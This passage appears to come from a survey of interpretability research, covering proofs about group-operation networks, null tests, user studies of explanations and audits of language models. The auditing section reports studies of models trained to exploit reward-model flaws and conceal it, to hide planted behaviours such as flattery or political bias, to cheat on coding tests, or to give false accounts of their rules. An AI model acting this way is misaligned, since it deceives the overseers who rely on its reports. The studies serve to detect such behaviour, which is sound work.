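
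1. The first weights turn each permutation into a matrix, ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The hidden layer multiplies them, which gives the matrix of the combined permutation, ρ(ab).
3. The output weights score each candidate c by adding up the diagonal of ρ(ab)·ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ undoes c. If c is right, the two cancel out and the sum is as large as it can be.

The cosines in the modular addition network are a special case in which the matrices are rotations. The evidence looked strong. Two of these diagonal sums accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the output scores, and the researchers could extract ρ(ab) from the hidden activations. Performance collapsed when they deleted the parts the algorithm needed, but did not suffer when they deleted the rest.

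Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained 128 networks of the same design on the same task and found a different algorithm. Suppose b moves the item in place 5 to place p, and a moves whatever is in place q to place 1. Doing both moves the item from place 5 to place 1 only if p = q. In their worked example, one hidden unit receives 2p − 6 from b and 6 − 2q from a, and a partner unit has the signs reversed:

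h1 = ReLU(2p − 2q), h2 = ReLU(2q − 2p)

Apart from the factor of 2, these are the hidden units of network A. Both are 0 exactly when p = q. There are 25 such comparisons, one for each pair of places, and together they identify the answer.

Both accounts predict much the same output scores. With ordinary permutation matrices, the diagonal sum in step 3 is the number of items that ab and c put in the same place, and a network that made the 25 comparisons could get the same number without multiplying any matrices. Extracting ρ(ab) from the activations doesn't show that the network multiplied matrices either, because a successful probe doesn't show how a network computed what the probe reads. Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the simplest case, where each matrix is a single number that marks a permutation as even or odd.

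Stander and colleagues then tested predictions specific to their account. If the network only has to detect whether p and q differ, replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, because one unit could then replace two. With this change, the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Reversing the signs of both inputs to the hidden units made no difference, while reversing only one reduced accuracy to 0. They point out that the matrix account gives no reason to expect the drop in loss.

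### Settling the dispute with proofs

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both groups had missed. The matrices permute a small, fixed set of vectors. In the main case for S5, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, which change places just as the five items do. Each hidden unit compares a pair of these vectors. The network does use the matrices that Chughtai and colleagues found, but for comparisons like those that Stander and colleagues described.

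To test this account, they wrote a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. Without an explanation, the program would have to try all 14,400 pairs of permutations. With one, it can take a shortcut:

1. Build an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate by how much the right answer is sure to beat the others in the ideal network.
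3. Calculate how far the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. If the difference is too small to change the winner, the real network must be right.

A wrong explanation weakens the guarantee but doesn't invalidate it. The new account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the S5 networks, and the program ran three times faster than trying every pair. Neither of the earlier explanations gave a useful guarantee on its own.

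This is a much stricter test than checking whether an explanation fits the activations, but a good explanation can still fail it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which introduced the method, found that small, patternless errors add up in the worst case until the guarantee is worthless, even when they do little harm in practice. The 55% of networks without a strong guarantee may therefore work the same way as the rest. A strong guarantee also doesn't prove that an explanation is the only one, because a different explanation might support an equally good proof.

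### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis reported brain activity related to the emotions in the photographs. It had tested so many points in the brain that some passed by chance, and it had not corrected for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability needs a similar check, which is to run the whole method on a network that can't contain the mechanism, such as one with random weights. If B random networks give B scores, then

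p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the real one) / (B + 1)

A small p means the real network's score would be unusual for a random one. Twenty random networks are enough to get below the usual 0.05 threshold, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

The paper applies this test to probes on BERT, a language model from 2018. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from 100 random versions at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only at the middle layers. On a small Pythia model, a probe could partly predict where places are from the numbers that represent their names, before any layer had processed them. The trained layers improved this prediction slightly compared with random layers.

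BERT may still represent whether a review is positive, despite these results. A review's verdict can often be predicted from its words, and random layers can preserve that information, just as autoencoder features for single words appear in random transformers. The test measures what the trained layers add. It wouldn't help us choose between p and q in network G, because both carry the answer.

### The cost of searching, and a chip with known workings

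Méloux and colleagues could list every circuit only because their networks were tiny. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which allow about 2 × 10⁴³ possible circuits even if we treat each head as indivisible. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024) that many versions of the search are intractable, meaning that no practical method is likely to solve every case, and that approximate answers are often just as hard to find. These are worst-case results, and trained networks may be easier to search. Still, researchers have to rely on shortcuts such as scoring one component at a time, and finding one good circuit this way doesn't show how many others there are.

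In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording tested standard neuroscience methods on a system that people already understand, the MOS 6502 chip from early home computers and game consoles. They simulated the chip running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time, and found some whose removal stopped only one of the games from starting. Calling these "Donkey Kong transistors" would be misleading, because a transistor does something far more basic, such as helping to add two numbers, and one game happened to depend on it. The activity of some transistors also tracked the brightness of the screen, although they had no special role in producing it.

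Removing one transistor at a time is a weak form of ablation, and Stander and colleagues' interventions show that a specific hypothesis lets us test much more. But the microprocessor is a useful standard for understanding because its engineers can describe how transistors form logic gates, how gates form adders and registers, and how these carry out a program, none of which appears in a list of the transistors that matter to each game.

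### What people want from understanding

Lipton argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018) that "interpretable" covers several properties. A person may be able to work through the whole model by hand, say what each part does, or understand the procedure that trained it. Network A has the first two properties. A large language model has neither, although we know its training procedure in detail. A linear model with thousands of heavily processed inputs may be no easier to follow than a network. Lipton demands that people who call a model interpretable say in which sense they mean it and what purpose that serves.

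In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), Rudin argues for using models simple enough to need no separate explanation. She argues that an explanation that always agreed with a black box would make the black box unnecessary, and one that sometimes disagrees can't be trusted when a person's freedom is at stake. Her main example is a set of three short rules about age, sex and previous offences, which predict rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a secret commercial formula that American courts have used. She also sees multiplicity as an advantage, because if many different models predict equally well, one of them is probably simple.

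Rudin's argument is hard to rebut for decisions based on a table of meaningful facts, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the opaque model. The argument is much weaker for tasks such as conversation or writing code, where nobody has a readable model that performs well. The weight-sparse transformers come closest, but they need far more compute to train and run than ordinary models of the same ability.

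In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Sullivan argues that scientists who use a model to learn about the world are usually limited by a lack of evidence connecting the model to its subject, which she calls *link uncertainty*. Doctors already know that the look of a mole is related to skin cancer, so a network that classifies photographs of moles can add to their understanding even if nobody can follow its steps. There is no such evidence for a network that predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces, and we couldn't learn from a full account of its circuits whether its predictions reflected a fact about faces or about how people pose. This standard doesn't help an engineer who needs to know what the network itself will do next.

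Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) goes further. People ask for interpretability because they want to justify decisions, prevent discrimination or resolve conflicts between a model and an expert, and she argues that they can often pursue these aims directly. For example, we can test whether a lending model discriminates by comparing its decisions across groups, without knowing how it made them. This works when the behaviour that matters shows up in testing, but it would not reveal a hidden trigger like the extra unit in the modified network B.

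Philosophers who study mechanisms question whether there must be one right explanation. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that biologists explain the same animal through its organs, cells and molecules, and that none of these levels is the real one. On this view, a larger autoencoder splitting one feature into several isn't necessarily a problem, since the coarse and fine features may serve different purposes. Williams and colleagues would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

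This removes some conflicts, but not all. Méloux and colleagues fixed the behaviour to explain and the kind of explanation in advance, so we can't reconcile their rival algorithms by saying each is right about a different level. Similarly, "the hidden layer multiplies matrices" and "the hidden layer compares places" are claims about the same step, and the network could be built so that one of them is false.

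### Proposals from 2026 for a more mature science

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set out questions that separate an observation from a claim about mechanism. Researchers should ask whether they are studying the right kind of part, whether the network uses the information they found there, what the part does with it, how the parts depend on one another, and what stays the same in other networks. At each step, they should also ask how much the result depends on the method of measurement.

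An example from neuroscience shows why dependence needs its own experiments. Each half of a mouse's brain has an area that is active before a planned movement. When researchers briefly silenced this area on one side, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay before the movement. The two sides are therefore partly redundant, like p and q in network G, but one can also restore the other. Silencing only one side might have suggested that it didn't matter.

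Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, want a theory of how training shapes networks, which they call *learning mechanics*. It would predict averages and overall trends, such as how performance improves with model size, and by design would omit most details of individual networks. They compare learning mechanics to physics, and mechanistic interpretability to biology. They would accept accurate predictions of what networks typically do, whereas Wu and colleagues proved what a network must do in the worst case.

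Such a theory might help with non-uniqueness. Chughtai and colleagues found that their networks always used matrices from the same family, but which ones varied with the random starting weights. A theory of training could explain why networks use that family even if nobody could predict which members a given network would use. For now, successes in AI usually come from experiments that did not set out to confirm a prediction, as *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) observes.

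### Full reverse-engineering or useful partial knowledge

In late 2025, two essays set out opposing goals for the field. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao of OpenAI, who had led the work on weight-sparse transformers, defended the aim of understanding networks completely. His main argument is that some hypotheses are very hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. For example, an honest model may give the same answers as a model that only acts honestly because it suspects it is being tested, and a real account of the mechanism could distinguish them.

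Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave up complete reverse-engineering as their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting from a specific safety problem, trying the simplest method first, and measuring progress on a task where researchers can verify success. The team's weak results with sparse autoencoders on practical tasks help explain the change.

For Gao's side, good evidence would be a small circuit people can follow that still produces the behaviour when everything else is frozen. Better evidence would be circuits that pass stricter tests in models people use, and that keep getting simpler as methods improve. If researchers kept finding readable circuits only in small models and on simple tasks, that would count against the programme. Non-uniqueness is also a more serious problem for this side because, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*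 notes, a researcher who believes that a network has one true algorithm needs evidence that distinguishes that algorithm from the alternatives.

In Nanda's view, good evidence would be a method that beats simple alternatives, such as a probe or a well-written prompt, on a problem that matters. The explanation would not have to be unique or even complete. A method that did well on the chosen tasks but failed on the problem they stood for would count against the pragmatic approach. Null tests are still needed, since a method can look useful until someone tries it on a random network.

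A result can meet one of the two standards without meeting the other. Suppose a probe catches 99% of a model's deceptive answers in testing, but nobody knows what the probe responds to. By the pragmatic standard, this is a success if nothing simpler does as well. By the ambitious standard, the main question is still open, because the 1% the probe misses might be random errors or cases where the model deceives by a different mechanism.

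## What people have been able to do with explanations

Researchers can apply the pragmatic standard by comparing how well people or programs do a task with and without an explanation. Explanations have helped expose some serious faults, but they have helped people predict a model's behaviour much less than one might expect.

### Predicting what a model will do

Someone who understands how a model works should be able to predict its answers. Researchers call this *simulatability* and test it in two ways. In *forward simulation*, a person predicts the model's answer to a new input. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person sees an input and the model's answer, then predicts the model's answer to a changed version of that input.

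Hase and Bansal used both tests in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). They compared five kinds of explanation on models that classified film reviews or predicted people's incomes from tabular data. The participants were students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. LIME raised their accuracy by about 11 percentage points on the income data but had no clear effect on the reviews. A method that compared each input with similar examples helped with counterfactual simulation. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped.

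Even a complete and faithful explanation can do harm. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and co-authors asked a total of 3,800 people to estimate New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, with its coefficients either shown or hidden. People who saw the coefficients of the two-fact model were best at predicting its outputs. But people who saw coefficients were worse at noticing when the model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, perhaps because they had too much else to look at.

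Most experiments on heat maps use photographs, where people can often guess the model's answer by recognising the object themselves. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, used jagged curves instead. They told 200 people that an AI sorted the curves into two classes, and gave them heat maps showing which part of each curve had decided its class. The rule was whether that part contained a peak or a valley. There was no real AI, so the researchers knew the rule and could control how much of the highlighted region fell in the right place. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the classes of 20 more without it:

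| Overlap with the right region | Average accuracy | Named the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%, so people learned almost nothing from maps with an overlap of 70% or less. The difference between 100% and 85% could be due to chance. Faithfulness therefore matters to users, although a small improvement in a faithfulness score may make no difference.

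The average for fully correct maps combines people who predicted the classes very well with others who were close to guessing. A heat map shows where to look, but the reader still has to work out what matters there. Participants' ratings of the explanations were related to how accurately they predicted the classes only when the maps were fully correct, so asking users whether an explanation helped is a poor way to detect a wrong one.

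Language models' explanations of their own answers seem to affect people's confidence in predicting the models more than their accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict its answer to a related question. When participants could also read GPT-4's explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance, so Hong and Roth's conclusion that the explanations help people seems generous. Some explanations misled participants. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly took this to mean that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous.

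User studies are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly ask language models to make the predictions instead. In the same study, explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. Part of this larger gain may have come from the models guessing more readily once they had an explanation. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) also warns that a language model can make its prediction without using the explanation. High accuracy would then be weak evidence that the explanation is good, and even weaker evidence that a person would find it useful.

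### Finding faults

LIME revealed that a newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting", and heat maps have exposed a similar problem in an image classifier. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* (2019), Lapuschkin and co-authors made heat maps for a classifier that recognised horses in photographs. Some maps highlighted a corner containing the photographer's tag, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. The classifier no longer found a horse when the researchers removed the tag, and it reported one in a picture of a car after they pasted the tag onto it.

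The classifier in this example used an older technique, which summarises patches of the image with fixed statistics and passes them to a linear classifier. It was not a deep network, though people often cite this as a fault that a heat map exposed in a neural network. The example still shows how to use a heat map well, because the researchers found a possible cause from the map and then tested it by changing the picture.

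In *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found similar faults in deep networks they trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The training images of patients with the disease came largely from different sources than those of patients without it. On new images from the same sources, the networks had an area under the curve of about 0.99, meaning they had about a 99% chance of giving a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than one without it. On images from other hospitals, the area under the curve fell below 0.8.

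The test at other hospitals was enough to show that something was wrong, and the explanations helped the researchers work out what it was. Heat maps highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body and the edges of the image, which have nothing to do with the patient's lungs. The researchers also trained a second kind of network to make an X-ray look as if it came from the other group, and some of its changes were to these same markings.

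In both examples, a person can see at once that the highlighted region is irrelevant. Adebayo and co-authors tested harder cases in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained networks on medical X-rays and photographs of dogs after adding a shortcut to the images in one class, such as a visible tag, a stripe or a slight blur of the background. They checked whether someone who didn't know about the shortcut could discover it from heat maps or two other kinds of explanation.

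The explanations were ineffective for this purpose, especially when the shortcut was the blur. A blurred background covers much of the image, so readers can't tell from a map that highlights the background which property of it matters. The same problem arose when LIME was applied to sepia photographs. Some heat maps also indicated a shortcut in networks that did not use it. Heat maps are therefore more useful for checking a suspected fault than for finding one nobody has thought of, and a map that shows no sign of a shortcut is weak evidence that the network has none.

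### Auditing language models

A language model can have faults that no single input reveals, such as a goal it has learned to conceal. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues), published by Anthropic in March 2025, describes a blind test of whether auditors could find such a goal. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during training. For example, if a reward model gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, the model would add chocolate even where it didn't belong. They also trained it not to admit doing this.

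Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model messages, and it failed. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. Since they had both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show how much the weights alone helped. The data included documents describing the flaws, so an auditor could find the answer directly by searching it.

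With only four teams and one model, that study also could not compare individual tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so that they could repeat the audit thousands of times. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They implanted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. Claude investigated each model with different sets of tools and ended each audit with ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

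Using only ordinary chat, Claude succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tools used only the target's inputs and outputs, and had another language model write many varied prompts for the target. One of them, which gave the target unfinished text to continue without the usual chat format, raised the success rate to 58.0%, but the same technique without the automatic prompts did no better than chat.

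Tools that use the model's internals raised the success rate on some models and lowered it on others. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and were trained less strongly against confessing it, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. In one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, Claude found the bias in 1 of 16 attempts using chat and in 8 of 16 using sparse autoencoder features, which pointed to AI policy as a subject to ask about. But with automatic prompting, it succeeded in 15 of 16.

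Claude sometimes failed to use evidence that the tools provided. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder showed features for the input format of programming contests, but Claude kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A better auditor might get more from the same tools, so these results depend on both the tool and the auditor.

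Questioning also works better on a model that is willing to explain itself. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, controlled for this by training 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten facts. Each followed a hidden rule that used between one and four of the facts. A third of the models also learned to explain their rule correctly, a third learned no explanation, and a third learned to give a false explanation that named other facts. A language model received ten of a model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool, and had to predict 90 more:

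| Added to the ten decisions | True explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Gradient | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

Asking the model worked best when its explanations were true. When they were missing or false, the gradient and *relevance patching*, a related method, worked best of the tools in the table. Sparse autoencoder features and circuit tracing did not reliably help in any of the three groups.

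To find the reason, Zhong and colleagues compared the scores that several tools gave to each fact. Whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in the scores from relevance patching, but at most about 2% for the tools not based on gradients. The other tools' scores mostly reflected which facts were present in the input, or nothing relevant. An auditor predicting these decisions needs to know what the output depends on, and a gradient measures that for small changes. The advantage is modest, however. A simple program given only the ten decisions and the information that the rule was a decision tree scored between 76.3% and 78.5%.

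Planted behaviour may also be unusually easy for internal tools to detect. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested such tools on odd behaviour that nobody had planted. Its automated procedure runs a model on many prompts, most of them from real conversations, picks out unexpected answers, and edits the prompts to find the cause. One prompt included a short function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 answers, Google's model Gemma gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. After the procedure renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 answers, so the original names had evidently caused it.

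Karvonen and colleagues then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether particular edits would change a model's behaviour. Claude always saw the conversation, and in some runs it could also use one of three tools that read activations. One tool listed sparse autoencoder features, and the other two used language models trained to describe activations or answer questions about them. None of the tools improved Claude's predictions. They also didn't help when models from two other companies made the predictions, or when the predictor had more access to the tools.

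The tools' outputs usually included both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour it caused, but they almost never connected the two. One tool's output included the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. This matters less with a planted secret, because a concept that is active in the network but absent from the prompt is suspicious by itself. With randomNum, the names "max" and "min" were already in the prompt. Claude needed to know whether Gemma's answer depended on them, and reading information from activations does not establish that.

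This experiment didn't test ablation or patching, so it isn't evidence against them. The researchers excluded interventions because changing the model comes close to running the experiment whose result Claude had to predict. They also point out that anyone with access to the model could edit the prompt instead. The result matters most for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model suspected a test without saying so. Auditors would like to use internal tools to answer those questions, but the tools' failure on easier ones is a reason for caution.

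Some researchers reply that internal tools are meant to suggest explanations, which people can then test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases where one of these tools had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older versions of Claude and asked for possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Four cases is a small sample, and people who know the cause may hint at it when they describe the behaviour. But the comparison is fair, and it is worth making whenever someone credits a tool with a discovery.

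### Teaching grandmasters

Explanations can also be useful for what a model knows about the world. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human player. Schut and co-authors, in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), tried to find ideas in the network that strong players did not already use. Their method had four steps:

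1. **Find a direction.** In a given position, compare the network's activations along the line of play AlphaZero preferred with those along a worse line, and look for a direction that separates them.
2. **Check that it is new.** Keep directions that are easier to build from the activations in AlphaZero's own games than from those in human games.
3. **Check that it can be taught.** Train a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate the direction, and see whether it then plays better in other positions of the same kind.
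4. **Teach people.** Give the surviving positions to grandmasters as puzzles.

Four leading grandmasters each attempted a first set of puzzles unaided, studied AlphaZero's moves in a second set, and then attempted a third. All four scored higher on the third set than on the first, by between 6 and 42 percentage points. Each set had only 12 or 16 puzzles, so the smallest improvement was a single extra puzzle. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on other positions, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or luck.

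The grandmasters studied positions and moves, without any description of the direction or how AlphaZero used it. The researchers used the network's activations to choose the examples, and the players worked out the idea for themselves. This kind of use depends less than most on the explanation being correct. If a direction represents nothing important inside AlphaZero but the positions chosen with it are instructive, the players have still learned something, and they can test it by playing.

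### What the law asks of an explanation

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons, such as high credit card balances, and cannot simply say that the applicant's score was too low. In the European Union, Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of how a high-risk AI system contributed to a decision that significantly affects them, and of the main elements of that decision. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which for uses such as credit scoring now begin on 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a separate chapter from those duties, so it isn't clear that the delay covers the right itself, though the right may be hard to use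 before then. Both laws mainly require a claim about dependence, meaning which facts about the person led to the result. An accurate attribution or counterfactual explanation could support such a claim without describing the network's internal steps. But the official commentary on the American rule lets lenders use either all applicants or those who only just passed as the baseline for comparison, and the two baselines can give different principal reasons for the same refusal.
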